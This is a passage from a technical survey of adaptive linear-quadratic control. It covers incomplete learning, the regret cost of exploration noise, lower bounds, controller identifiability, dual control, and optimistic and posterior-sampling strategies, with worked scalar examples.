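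*Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) recounts that Kumar established the general result for LQR in 1983. When the agent chooses from a finite list of models, least squares can converge with positive probability to a false one, and the long-run average cost is then strictly above the optimum. Borkar and Varaiya had found a similar example in 1979 for Markov chains, systems that jump at random between a limited number of states.

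The results are less definite when the range of models is continuous. Campi and Kumar use earlier theorems to show that, for Gaussian noise and all true systems outside a set of measure zero, the least-squares estimates converge to some random limit. The remaining error lies entirely in directions about which information stops accumulating. They then argue that we should expect the limiting model to match the true system's closed-loop behaviour, but that nothing corrects the rest of the model. A suboptimal limit is therefore the natural outcome, but the argument doesn't estimate how large the loss typically is. The table suggests that the loss could be trivial or severe, depending on where the estimates stop.

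Their remedy uses the fact that self-confirming models predict a higher cost than the true model does. It adds a small bonus for models with a low predicted cost and lets the bonus grow slowly with time. In the two-model example, the true model predicts a cost of 1.618 and the false model 2.73, so the true model's larger bonus eventually outweighs the false model's fixed lead.

### Why the self-tuning regulator escaped

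The self-tuning regulator of Åström and Wittenmark still finds the right control law whenever its estimates converge, because it minimises the variance of the output, with no penalty on the input.

In the scalar example, a zero input weight makes the optimal gain α/β, which cancels the whole deviation in one move, so the agent expects a closed loop of zero. If the data match this prediction, the true closed loop, 1 − k, is also zero, so the gain k is 1, which is optimal. The agent may still have the wrong model, such as (2, 2) or (0.1, 0.1), but this doesn't make its control worse, because any pair with α = β gives the same gain.

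Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985) proved in *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm* that this happens with a simpler estimator than least squares. Under minimum variance control, the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters, unless a controller of lower order would do equally well. There is a positive probability that the multiple is not 1, and for some systems it is never 1, but the controller is still correct.

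Under minimum variance control, one can check from the data whether the controller is optimal. Åström and Wittenmark's first theorem showed that if the regulator converges, certain covariances of the output, and of the input with the output, are zero. In the scalar example, successive states are uncorrelated only if the gain is 1, so anyone could verify that the controller is optimal without knowing a or b. This check no longer works once the objective also penalises the input. The best closed-loop coefficient is 0.382 if b is 1, but it would be 0.79 if a were 0.81 and b were 0.1, and one cannot tell from the states alone which case applies.

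Polderman found in the 1989 monograph that pole assignment, a second common design goal, is safe for the same reason. In pole assignment, the engineer prescribes the eigenvalues of the closed loop instead of minimising a cost. The agent learns the closed loop from its data, so if the model predicts the prescribed eigenvalues and the data match this prediction, the true closed loop has them too.

Kumar (1984), in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, argued that self-tuning occurs for minimum variance but generally fails for other costs. Kumar used a cost that penalises the variance of both the input and the output, and approximated the path of the estimates by a differential equation whose resting points show where the estimates can settle. Kumar noted one case in which self-tuning can still be expected, when the system has a long enough delay. Kumar published a fuller paper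 with Lin and Seidman in 1985.

In 1986, Polderman proved that if A is invertible, an agent acting on its best estimate has to learn the true system to settle on the optimal gain. No other model both implies that gain and fits the data collected under it. When the input weight is positive, many wrong models imply the right gain, but they predict the wrong closed loop. For example, the pair (0.896, 0.5) implies the correct gain of 0.618 but predicts a closed loop of 0.587 instead of 0.382. The agent's data would contradict this model, so least squares would move away from it and lose the correct gain.

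The proof is short in the scalar case. A model that passes both tests has the same gain k and closed loop f as the true system, and therefore the same P. Since k = βPf, it must also have the true β. This argument fails if f is zero. When a = 0, for instance, the best gain is 0 whatever b is, so the agent never learns b, but it doesn't need b to choose the best gain.

Even when the theorem applies, a small input weight may do little harm. If the weight in the example is 0.01 instead of 1, an agent that believes b = 0.1 settles on a gain of 0.91. The optimum is 0.99, and the excess cost is below 1 per cent. Whether the agent can reach the exact optimum depends on whether the weight is zero or positive, but the loss changes gradually with the weight. Vignola and colleagues have since extended the analysis to costs that penalise some inputs and leave others free. Under these costs, some ignorance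 is harmless even when A is invertible.

### Incomplete learning in pricing and dosing

Economists and statisticians met the same difficulty in problems that have no state to control. Polderman's monograph illustrates it with two slot machines. A gambler plays each machine ten times and then always plays the one with the better record. Suppose the first machine pays out with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.2. With a probability of about 2.5 per cent, the first machine pays nothing in its ten games while the second pays at least once. The gambler then never returns to the first machine, although it is the better one, because its recorded success rate stays at zero while the second machine's stays above zero.

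The economist Michael Rothschild called this incomplete learning in 1974. He showed that even a gambler who plans optimally, but discounts future winnings, has a positive probability of never finding the better machine. Stopping early is therefore not always a mistake. When the future counts for less than the present, the immediate loss from one more experiment may exceed its later benefit. This reasoning does not justify stopping early for an agent judged by its long-run average cost.

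In 1976, the statistician T. W. Anderson and the economist John B. Taylor conjectured, on the basis of simulations, that an agent choosing from a continuous range of inputs would learn the right one without deliberate experimentation. Their agent tries to hold an output at a target value. It re-estimates the response by least squares and uses the latest estimate to choose each input. Lai and Robbins disproved the conjecture in 1982 with an example in which the inputs converge to the edge of the permitted range, although the right input lies elsewhere. An agent can get stuck at an edge because it stops varying its input. For example, a seller who faces an unknown demand line and always charges the maximum price learns about demand at that price but nothing about the line's slope. Den Boer and Zwart proved a similar result for pricing in 2014.

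Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, showed that learning can stop even without edges. In their basic model, the agent chooses x and observes y = θx + noise, where θ is unknown. At x = 0 the observation contains only noise, so if the agent's rule sets x = 0 at some estimate, an agent that reaches that estimate stays there. They proved that, with Gaussian noise, the estimates converge to this uninformative value with positive probability whenever the true θ differs from it, for any smooth rule that responds to the estimate at a rate bounded above and below.

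The theorem does not specify how large the probability is, but in one simulation the estimate converged to 1 in 20 per cent of 2,000 runs. The true θ was 2.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 3, and the rule was x = θ̂ − 1, where θ̂ is the current estimate, so an estimate of 1 set x to 0 and ended the learning. Extending the runs from 10,000 periods to 30,000 did not change the percentage. The noise was large compared with the effect of the first input, so the figure is an illustration and not a typical rate.

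The recursive form of least squares shows what attracts the estimate to the wrong value. Let J be the sum of squared inputs so far. Under the rule in the simulation, the next input is

x(t+1) = x(t) × [1 + noise/J + x(t)(θ − θ̂)/J].

Only the last term pulls the estimate towards the truth, and it almost vanishes near x = 0. There, x is in effect multiplied repeatedly by random factors that average 1. Such products usually shrink. For example, a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original. As x shrinks, J stops growing and no further information arrives. Keskin and Zeevi proved that the estimate converges to the truth if J grows without limit and to the uninformative value if it doesn't.

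They describe how this could arise in medicine. A physician knows how patients respond on average to the standard dose, x₀, and wants to learn how the response changes with the dose. At dose x, the expected response differs from the known one by θ(x − x₀), and the physician gives higher doses if patients seem more responsive. If the estimate of θ leads the physician to choose exactly x₀, new patients provide no information about θ, because x − x₀ is zero. The physician keeps giving the standard dose because the results match expectations, even though it may be the wrong dose for the patients.

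In one pricing model, expected demand is proportional to p^(−θ), where p is the price and the seller knows the constant of proportionality but not the elasticity θ. At a price of 1, expected demand is the same whatever the elasticity. If each unit costs 0.5 to make, the most profitable price is 0.5θ/(θ − 1), so a seller who believes that θ is 2 charges 1. If the true elasticity is 3, the best price is 0.75, and a seller who stays at 1 earns about 16 per cent less than it could, even though sales match its forecast.

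An agent can stay stuck even when the true θ changes, because at x = 0, θ has no effect on what the agent observes. When Keskin and Zeevi let the true θ rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, 20 per cent of the runs still converged to 1. They proved that the agent has a positive probability of getting stuck if θ's fluctuations are bounded and stay on one side of the uninformative value. Learning resumes only if θ drifts away from that value faster than a critical rate, so that even a tiny input eventually produces a visible effect.

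They propose estimating from only a window of recent data. Discarding old data gives new observations more weight and makes the estimate less likely to freeze. They proved that, with suitably chosen windows, the agent avoids incomplete learning in a fairly general class of fixed and slowly changing environments, without deliberate experiments. If the permitted values of θ exclude the uninformative one, the agent doesn't need to discard old data, and its estimate under plain certainty equivalence converges to the truth with probability one.

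## What deliberate exploration costs

An agent that always acts on its best estimate can stop learning, because its input settles to a fixed multiple of the state. The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the input, so that u = −K̂x + η, where K̂ is the gain computed from the current estimate and η has mean zero and variance s². With well-chosen noise, regret grows like √T. If the agent knows neither A nor B, no other way of exploring improves on that rate. In the scalar example the extra cost is about 1 per cent over 10,000 periods, and with the right prior knowledge it nearly disappears.

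### Noise against error

Any input other than the optimal one, −Kx, adds to the total cost. Vignola and colleagues give the exact amount. Expected regret is the expected sum, over all periods, of

(u + Kx)ᵀ S (u + Kx), with S = R + BᵀPB,

plus a term that depends only on the first and last states. In the scalar example S is 2.618, because each unit of squared deviation costs 1 in control effort and 1.618 through its effect on the next state.

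Noise of variance s² therefore costs 2.618 s² per period, however good the estimates are. A gain that is off by e changes the input by ex, so it costs 2.618 e² times the variance of the state. With a gain of 1 instead of 0.618, for instance, the state has variance 1 and the extra cost is 2.618 × 0.382² = 0.382 per period, the difference between 2.00 and 1.618 in the first table of gains.

More noise means smaller errors. After T periods the estimate of b has a variance of about 1/(s²T), and the error in the gain is proportional to the error in b. Since the cost depends on the square of the gain error, the loss per period is proportional to 1/(s²T), and over T periods it adds up to something proportional to 1/s². So

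regret ≈ c₁ s²T + c₂/s²,

where the constants depend on the system. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which requires s² to be proportional to 1/√T. Each term is then proportional to √T. An agent that doesn't know how long it will run can let the variance shrink as t^(−1/2), which gives the same rate.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018) used the same balancing argument but got a worse rate. Their agent chooses a controller that should work for every model within the margin of error of its estimate, and their bound on the resulting loss was proportional to the error, not to its square. The error is about 1/(s√T), so the bound over T periods is about √T/s. Balancing this against the loss from exploring, s²T, gives s² = T^(−1/3) and a regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million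 periods, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

Dean and colleagues proved that the agent's expected regret is at least of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, because it keeps adding so much noise. In the scalar example, noise with variance t^(−1/3) adds about 1,820 to the total control cost over 10,000 periods, or 11 per cent of the optimal total of 16,180. Noise with variance t^(−1/2) adds about 520.

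Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that the agent could use less noise if it treated its estimate as exact. They proved that the loss from certainty equivalence is proportional to the squared error once the error is small enough. The optimal gain minimizes a smooth cost function, so a small deviation from it changes the cost only to second order. The harder part of the proof was showing that small errors in A and B cause only small errors in the solution of the Riccati equation, and bounding their size. They credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves √T regret.

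The cautious controller is still useful because its stability guarantee holds for much larger estimation errors than the guarantee for certainty equivalence does. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important while uncertainty is moderate. Certainty equivalence performs better in the long run, but an agent that relies on it needs more accurate estimates before it can start safely.

### The scalar example

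Let the noise have variance α/√t in period t. These variances add up to about 2α√T, so the noise costs 5.24α√T.

The agent learns the closed loop quickly, so most of the remaining error lies along the invisible direction, where an error of δ in b comes with an error of 0.618δ in a. *Controller Identifiability* contains a formula for how the optimal gain responds to such a change. With one state and one input, the response per unit of δ is P times the closed loop, divided by S. Here that is 1.618 × 0.382/2.618 = 0.236. The resulting cost per period is 2.618 × 1.17 × (0.236δ)², or about 0.17δ². In period t the estimate of b has a variance of about 1/(2α√t), and summing over all periods gives (0.17/α)√T. Altogether,

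regret ≈ (5.24α + 0.17/α)√T.

This is smallest near α = 0.18, where it is about 1.9√T.

| α | Cost of noise | Cost of error | Regret over 10,000 periods | Share of optimal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26 | 342 | 368 | 2.3% |
| 0.18 | 94 | 95 | 189 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 262 | 34 | 296 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 524 | 17 | 541 | 3.3% |

Doubling or halving the best value of α raises the regret by only a quarter. The share falls as the run gets longer, to about 0.12 per cent after a million periods.

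The figure of 1.9 may be somewhat too high, because the formula counts only the information that comes from added noise. Wang and Janson (2022), in *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics*, treat the noise and the effect of gain errors together as the agent's deviation from optimal feedback. In the scalar example with α = 0.18, the two are about equally large. If the gain keeps changing, its errors also vary the ratio of input to state, and the agent learns something from this variation, which already adds to its regret. Dean and colleagues suspected this because, in their simulations, methods that added no noise estimated the system about as well as their own. Wang and Janson also proved that a noise variance of exactly t^(−1/2) gives a regret of order √T, without the logarithmic factors in earlier bounds.

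A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes small errors. With α = 0.18 and no other data, the estimate of b still has a standard deviation of about 0.53 after 100 periods, so it has the wrong sign about 3 per cent of the time. A sensible agent would use more noise at the start, or begin with a controller known to be stable. The 1.2 per cent covers only the cost of learning after this dangerous early phase.

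### Why no cleverer scheme does better

Simchowitz and Foster proved that, for any non-degenerate LQR system with n states and m inputs and any algorithm, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm's expected regret is at least of order m√(nT). This disproved a conjecture by Faradonbeh and colleagues that regret in LQR would grow only like log T, as it does in many online-learning problems with quadratic losses.

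Two scalar systems illustrate the argument. The first is the usual example, with a = b = 1, and the second has a = 1.124 and b = 1.2. Under a gain of 0.618, both have a closed loop of 0.382, so an agent that always uses this gain can never tell them apart. But the optimal gain for the second system is 0.655, and an agent that keeps using 0.618 there loses about 52 over 10,000 periods.

To find out which system it has, the agent must apply inputs that differ from −0.618x. A deviation of d separates the two predictions of the next state by 0.2d, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Deviations whose squares add up to 100 would add about 262 to the control cost and separate the two hypotheses by two standard deviations, which is still far from certainty.

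Now let the difference in b be δ instead of 0.2. Ignoring the difference adds a cost proportional to δ²T, and detecting it adds a cost proportional to 1/δ². Detecting a difference of 1 with the same reliability adds only about 10. A difference of 0.02 is hard to detect, but ignoring it adds less than 1 over 10,000 periods. Differences of order T^(−1/4) are the troublesome ones, because both costs are then of order √T. An agent that has to perform well on both systems can't avoid incurring one cost or the other.

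Better-designed experiments do not reduce the regret needed to reach a given accuracy. Whether the agent adds random noise, plans its inputs in advance or varies its gain, both its regret and what it learns about the invisible direction are proportional to the sum of its squared deviations from optimal feedback. In the scalar example, estimating b to within a standard deviation of ε requires a regret of about 2.618/ε², whether the agent experiments in one burst or over years. That is about 262 for an ε of 0.1 and about 26,000 for an ε of 0.01. Dean and colleagues proved a related bound, which ties an algorithm's regret to the smallest eigenvalue of its information matrix, and conjectured from it that any algorithm needs a regret of order 1/ε² to reach an accuracy of ε. More elaborate strategies such as optimism and posterior sampling are subject to the same lower bound.

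Doubling the number of inputs, m, doubles the regret, while doubling the number of states, n, raises it by 41 per cent. The agent must add noise to all m inputs to learn nm directions that the system's own noise doesn't reveal. If the added noise has variance s², estimation error contributes about nm/s² to the regret over T steps, and the added noise itself contributes about ms²T. Balancing the two gives a regret of about m√(nT). The n² entries of the closed loop add only about n² log T, because the system's own noise reveals them. Simchowitz and Foster proved that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves the m√(nT) rate if the agent re-estimates the system at intervals that double in length. For ten states and two inputs, m√n is 6.3, while the corresponding factor in the earlier bound of Mania and colleagues, √((n + m)³T), is 42.

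These results settle how regret depends on T, n and m, but they don't settle the constants. The upper bound includes a factor of the norm of P to the power 5.5, and the lower bound is divided by the square of that norm. If the norm is 10, those factors are about 316,000 and 1/100. A better algorithm could therefore still have much lower regret on systems that are difficult to control.

The success of simple noise also does not carry over to reinforcement learning in general. Simchowitz and Foster point out that naive exploration can take exponentially long in problems with discrete states and actions. An agent in a maze, for example, may have to make a particular series of moves before it sees anything useful. In LQR, the matrices are the same in every state, so a disturbance in any state provides information about them.

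### When the price nearly vanishes

The lower bound requires an invisible direction that changes the optimal gain. If the agent in the scalar example knows that b = 1, no such direction exists, and it learns a without adding noise. A calculation like the one above then gives a regret of about 1.8 log T, which is 17 after 10,000 periods and 25 after a million, compared with 189 and about 1,890 when b is unknown. Vignola and colleagues cite earlier proofs that regret is polylogarithmic, meaning it grows no faster than a power of log T, when B is known. The same is true when A is known, if the optimal gain meets a condition that makes the inputs informative enough.

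*Controller Identifiability*, published in September 2026, gives a general condition for systems where A and B depend linearly on some unknown parameters. Controller identifiability holds if the derivative of the optimal gain is zero in every direction that is invisible under optimal feedback. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when all sufficiently close systems that look the same under the optimal gain also have the same optimal gain.

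The main theorem covers an agent that starts with a reference model and knows that the true parameters are within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of it. All inputs carry a positive penalty. The theorem says how the regret of the best possible policy grows on the worst system in that range, and there are only three possibilities. A system with two separate channels can produce all of them:

z(t+1) = a z(t) + b₁ u₁(t) + w₁(t), y(t+1) = b₂ u₂(t) + w₂(t).

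The y channel has no memory, so u₂ can't correct an existing deviation and the best choice is always u₂ = 0. The agent therefore never learns b₂, but it doesn't need b₂ to act optimally.

| Unknown parameters | Effect on the optimal gain | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| b₂ | None | Bounded |
| a and b₂ | Depends on a, which the closed loop reveals | log T |
| a, b₁ and b₂ (a not zero) | Depends on an invisible combination of a and b₁ | √T |

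When T is 10,000, T^(−1/4) is 0.1, so this agent already knows the system rather well. It could ignore all its data and keep the reference gain, which would be off by an amount of order T^(−1/4). The resulting loss would be of order T^(−1/2) per period and √T in total. Learning therefore cannot improve on the growth rate of not learning when controller identifiability fails. If the condition holds, the paper's algorithm achieves a loss of order log T by estimating only the visible parameters and leaving the others at their reference values. In simulations with up to 16,384 periods, its loss grew roughly in proportion to log T even though its error in the invisible parameter never shrank.

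If A is invertible and controller identifiability holds at the reference model, regret of order log T is also possible when the range of uncertainty is small but does not shrink with T. However, if A is invertible and every input is penalised, controller identifiability holds only if every unknown parameter can be identified from data collected under optimal feedback. Physical systems sampled at short intervals usually have an invertible A, so in practice an engineer who penalises every input can expect logarithmic regret only if they already know much of the dynamics.

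Regret rates vary more when the agent cannot see the whole state. *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) studies systems with noisy, partial measurements and a fixed range of possible models. Regret in these systems can be bounded, logarithmic, linear, or proportional to a fractional power of T, such as T^(1/3) in one example. In principle, a finite calculation can determine the rate before the agent collects any data.

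Regret is linear if the cost includes something that the agent can neither measure nor infer. In Liu's example, the agent measures one state component with noise, and that component affects a second one with unknown strength θ. The second component adds to the cost, but the agent doesn't measure it and it never affects the first. The right input depends on θ, which no experiment can reveal. If the cost depends only on the inputs and on what the agent measures, regret grows with an exponent of at most one half.

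### Inputs that cost nothing

Exploration can become unnecessary when there is no penalty on the input. In the scalar case with R = 0, known as the minimum variance problem, parameter changes that the data can't reveal don't change the optimal gain, so controller identifiability holds.

Vignola and colleagues turned this into a finite-time guarantee in November 2026. Their agent starts with a gain known to be stabilising and adds noise during a warm-up period proportional to log T. It then uses certainty equivalence without added noise. If the state or the computed gain ever becomes too large, it returns to the initial gain permanently. They proved that expected regret is at most of order log² T whenever controller identifiability holds, including when the cost function penalises some inputs and not others. The agent needs to know T and rough bounds on the system beforehand. The warm-up has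 to reduce the probability of failure to about 1/T², because an agent that returns to its initial gain early may incur regret proportional to T.

With several states, the agent also has to know which combinations of states the input can push directly, even when the penalty is zero. Vignola and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that balances a pole. Force on the cart changes the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity in a ratio that depends only on the pole's length, which anyone can measure. They simulated one agent that knew this ratio and another that estimated the two effects separately, in 100 runs of 700,000 periods each. The first agent's regret was consistent with slow, polylogarithmic growth, and the second's grew visibly faster.

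They also proved that a lower bound of order √T can apply even when R = 0. In their family of systems, the input has an unknown effect θ on one state component, and θ may be zero. At θ = 0 the best input is zero, which reveals nothing about θ. For any fixed nonzero θ, regret is still at most of order log² T, but the constant grows without limit as θ approaches zero. At R = 0 the lower bound is 0.00036√T − 2.4, which is negative until T reaches about 44 million.

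Growth rates can also mislead in the other direction. With an input weight of 0.01, controller identifiability fails in the scalar example, so regret eventually grows as √T. The earlier calculation now gives a coefficient of 0.028, which adds only 2.8 to regret over 10,000 periods. The visible errors add about log T, or 9 over the same time, and the √T term overtakes them only after roughly 200,000 periods. For a machine that runs for a limited time, a very small input penalty is therefore nearly as good as none.

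### What regret leaves out

The total cost varies randomly by more than learning adds to it. In the scalar example with Gaussian noise, the total cost under the optimal controller has a standard deviation of about 2.65√T, or 265 over 10,000 periods, while learning adds 189. Someone who saw only the total cost of one run could not reliably tell a learning agent from a perfectly informed one. A longer run would not help, because both quantities grow like √T. Telling the agents apart takes many runs, or a simulation that gives both the same disturbances.

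Regret is also a sum, so it doesn't show when the losses occurred. A single excursion to a state of 10.8, ten times the normal standard deviation, adds 1.618 × 10.8², or about 189, to regret. Learning adds the same amount over 10,000 periods. On a ship or an aircraft, such an excursion might be a disaster.

The added noise is unlikely to cause such an excursion. With α = 0.18, the noise variance after 100 periods is 0.018. If the gain is right, noise of that size raises how often the state goes beyond ±3 from one period in 180 to one in 167. A badly wrong gain is much more dangerous, and deliberate noise makes wrong gains less likely to last. In LQR without hard limits, deliberate exploration therefore mostly adds a small running cost, and the large swings come from acting on poor estimates.

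Published comparisons can hide these swings. Dean and colleagues compared four adaptive methods in 500 simulated runs and found very similar regret at the median and 90th percentile. But every run began with 100 periods under a stabilising controller with added noise, and the regret excluded those periods. When the researchers calculated each controller's control cost if adaptation stopped at that point, their robust method did better than the others. That difference, which the regret curves barely show, would matter to an operator who might have to switch off learning at short notice.

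A second experiment, modelled on a server farm with unpredictable demand, also measured the largest state in each run. The controller allowed very large states when there was no constraint on them, but they stayed much smaller when there was one.

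## Ways of choosing what to try

Adding noise to the inputs reduces performance only slightly in the long run, but the noise's size and direction don't depend on what the agent still needs to know. An ideal agent would weigh each input's immediate effect on performance against the value of the information it brings. Feldbaum's dual control does this by treating the agent's uncertainty as part of the state.

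### Dual control over two periods

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, studied a problem small enough to solve. The system is

x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) + b u(t) + 3.5 + w(t),

so a constant push of 3.5 drives the state away from zero. The agent starts at zero and chooses two inputs. Each period costs half of x² + 0.2u², where x is the state that the input leads to, and the noise has variance 0.2. The agent knows everything except b. In one of their seven cases its prior for b is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5, so it doesn't know which way its input pushes.

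The solution works backwards. In the last period there is no future in which to use new information, so the agent needs only its current estimate b̂ and the variance p of that estimate. If the state would reach m without control, the best input is

u = −b̂m / (0.2 + b̂² + p),

and the expected cost, apart from noise, is half of m²(0.2 + p)/(0.2 + p + b̂²). This cost is low when the estimate is precise and far from zero.

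The first input u(0) affects the precision, because after one observation p = 1/(2 + 5u(0)²). The agent can't know in advance what b̂ will be, but it can work out the distribution of b̂ and average the second-period cost over it.

| First input | Cost in period 1 | Cost in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 24.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 18.2 |
| 1.67 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
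| 3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 19.2 |

Bar-Shalom and Tse found that the best input was 1.67 by simulating 10,000 runs for each input they tried. Compared with doing nothing, it adds about 1.0 to the cost of the first period and reduces the cost of the second by 7.5. By symmetry, −1.67 is just as good. Either choice has an even chance of pushing the state the wrong way. If b is one standard deviation from zero, the state goes to about 4.7 or 2.3 instead of 3.5. Dual control allows this risk because it minimises expected cost, and it would need an extra constraint if the state had to stay below 4.7.

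With a third period, the agent needs the best second input for every combination of x, b̂ and p that it might face, and that input must itself take later learning into account. The value of being in a given position satisfies a Bellman equation,

V(x, b̂, p, t) = min over u of E[cost + V(x′, b̂′, p′, t+1)],

where the primes mark next period's values. A grid with 100 values for each of the three quantities has a million points. If a is unknown as well, there are six quantities and 10¹² points. A system with ten states and two inputs has 208: ten for the state, 120 for the estimates and 78 for the uncertainty about them.

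Researchers have therefore solved only very small problems numerically. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986) did so for a system like the scalar example, but with the value of *a* known to be 1. For larger systems, Bar-Shalom and Tse approximated future costs by a second-order expansion around a planned path. A run of 20 periods with three states and six unknown parameters took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 mainframe. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Strategy for Dual Adaptive Control* solves the Bellman equation only at points that simulated controllers visit. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, used a small neural network to approximate the solution for an integrator whose gain changes over time. The controller performed much better than one that ignored uncertainty or one that was merely cautious.

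### Caution and the turn-off trap

A cautious controller uses the last-period formula in every period. Suppose that there is no penalty on the input, and let d be the state the agent expects next period if it does nothing. The cautious input is then

u = −b̂d / (b̂² + p).

With b̂ = 0.5, the input is −2d if the agent is certain, −d if p is 0.25 and −0.4d if p is 1. Using a smaller input when uncertainty is greater makes sense for a single period, because an input of u adds pu² to the expected squared deviation. But the rule doesn't account for the value of information, and the lecture course *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2026) calls any learning under it "accidental".

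In the two-period problem with b̂ = 0, the cautious input is zero. The agent learns nothing about b, so its second input is zero too, and its expected cost is 37 per cent above the optimum. Certainty equivalence and two more elaborate learning rules that Bar-Shalom and Tse tested give the same result. The total cost is symmetric about u = 0, so its slope there is zero. A method that looks for a flat point can therefore stop at u = 0, although a small input in either direction would lower the cost.

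The trap is worse when b drifts. Once p is much larger than b̂², the cautious input is about −b̂d/p, and with noise of variance 1, observing its effect reduces p by only about b̂²d². If the drift adds 0.05 to p every period and d is typically about 1, the agent's uncertainty grows while b̂ stays below about 0.22. As uncertainty grows, the inputs get weaker and yield less information, until the agent has practically stopped acting. Control engineers call this turn-off, the subject of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

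In a system that drifts without control, turn-off ends once the state has drifted far enough to cause a large input. The agent can stay inactive for much longer if the system is stable by itself. Ritschel considers the cautious controller useful when the parameters are constant or nearly so, but unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

Many practical dual controllers start from the cautious rule and add some probing, as Wittenmark (2002) explains in *Adaptive dual control*. The engineer can set a minimum size for the input, limit how large the uncertainty may become, or add a reward for information to the objective. One such reward, in Ritschel's course, leads to the input

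u = −b̂d / (b̂² − ρp).

Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious rule, and setting it to 0 gives certainty equivalence. A positive ρ makes the agent act more strongly than its estimate alone justifies. With b̂ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the input is −1.43d, −2d and −3.33d for ρ = −1, 0 and 1, respectively. Its magnitude grows without limit as ρ approaches 2.5, so a reward for information needs a cap.

### When the best plan is to experiment less

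MacRae (1972), in *Linear Decision with Experimentation*, found that an agent that plans to learn may act less boldly than a cautious one. In a four-period version of the problem above, with a prior mean of −0.5 for b, a prior variance of 0.5 and no penalty on the input, the first input is 7.0 under certainty equivalence, 4.0 under the cautious rule and 3.1 under MacRae's learning rule.

The agent has to counter the constant push anyway, so it will learn about b without a separate experiment. A large input now is risky because its effect is uncertain, and the agent will know more later. It can therefore be better to do less at first and correct the state afterwards. This effect was stronger over longer horizons. With 16 periods, the cautious rule's first input rose to 4.4, while the learning rule's stayed at 3.1. But when the prior variance was 2, the learning rule's first input was always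 at least as large as the cautious rule's.

MacRae used an approximation that holds the future estimate at its present value and predicts only how its variance will shrink. Bar-Shalom and Tse later used simulation to find the optimal input for two-period versions of two of these problems. It was slightly below the cautious input in both (1.63 versus 1.71, and 2.46 versus 2.69), but above it in their other five cases.

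The gains from planning to learn can also be small. In the problem with an optimum of 2.46, the cautious rule's cost was only 0.3 per cent above the optimum, while that of certainty equivalence was 37 per cent above it. Most of the benefit came from allowing for uncertainty, and very little from planning to reduce it. Active probing made a large difference only when the agent had no idea of the input's sign. In *Dual Control*, Rantzer describes a similar pattern in integrator problems solved numerically, where the optimal controller acts more when uncertainty about b is large. Greater uncertainty can therefore call for either caution or probing, as Bar-Shalom (1981) also concluded in *Stochastic dynamic programming*. No fixed preference for exploration is right for every system.

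### Optimism

Most recent LQR algorithms don't try to calculate the value of information. They use simpler rules that make the agent depart from its best estimate, and several of these share the √T regret rate of added noise. An optimistic agent repeats the following steps:

1. Build a confidence region that contains the true dynamics with high probability.
2. For every model in the region, calculate the lowest cost that any controller could achieve.
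3. Choose the model with the lowest such cost, and use its optimal gain.
4. Keep that gain until there is enough new data, then start again.

This keeps the agent from getting stuck with a self-confirming model, as it can under certainty equivalence. If the region contains the true system, the cost the agent predicts is at most the true optimum, and its actual long-run cost is at least that. If the two costs are equal, the agent is already acting optimally; otherwise, its model must be wrong about the closed loop, and the data will contradict it. Campi and Kumar's bonus for models with a low predicted cost relies on the same argument.

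The stuck agent believed that b = 0.1 and a = 0.81, and it used a gain of 0.21 at a cost of 2.73 per period. The model with b = 2 and a = 1.21 fits its past data equally well and predicts a cost of only 1.31. If that model is the most favourable one in the region, the agent switches to a gain of 0.51. It expects a closed loop of 0.19, but the true one is 0.49, so new data soon rule the model out. The switch still lowers the cost to 1.66.

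The search in steps 2 and 3 is easy with two unknown numbers but gets hard as the number grows. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018) object in *Input Perturbations for Adaptive Control and Learning* that it requires repeatedly solving non-convex matrix problems to high precision. Optimistic agents also need to know something about the noise and the closed loop in advance. The same researchers' earlier paper, *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems* (2017), showed that optimism is nearly optimal for a broad class of systems, including some with heavy-tailed noise. That analysis leaves stabilisation to a separate algorithm, which an operator worried about stability would run first.

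### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, replaces the search with a random draw of one model from the agent's posterior distribution. In LQR, this distribution is centred on the least-squares estimate, with a covariance proportional to V(t)⁻¹. The agent uses the optimal gain for the sampled model until the next draw. The sampled models vary little in directions the agent knows well and a lot in uncertain ones, so the agent experiments mostly where it lacks information. Each update only requires solving an ordinary Riccati equation.

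The drawback is that the agent acts on a random draw, which adds a second error to the one already in its estimate. In the scalar example, the estimate of b had the wrong sign about 3 per cent of the time after 100 periods with added noise. The error in a posterior draw at that point has twice the variance of the error in the estimate, and the draw has the wrong sign about 9 per cent of the time. A draw with the wrong sign usually implies a gain close to zero, so the state wanders until the next draw.

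Faradonbeh and colleagues report a similar weakness in a related method that adds a random matrix to the least-squares estimate. Its regret grows at the right rate in the long run, but can be high over short periods because the state fluctuates often and widely. Bartos and colleagues write that, for systems with more than one state, the best existing theory of posterior sampling still requires added noise.

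### An exploration bonus

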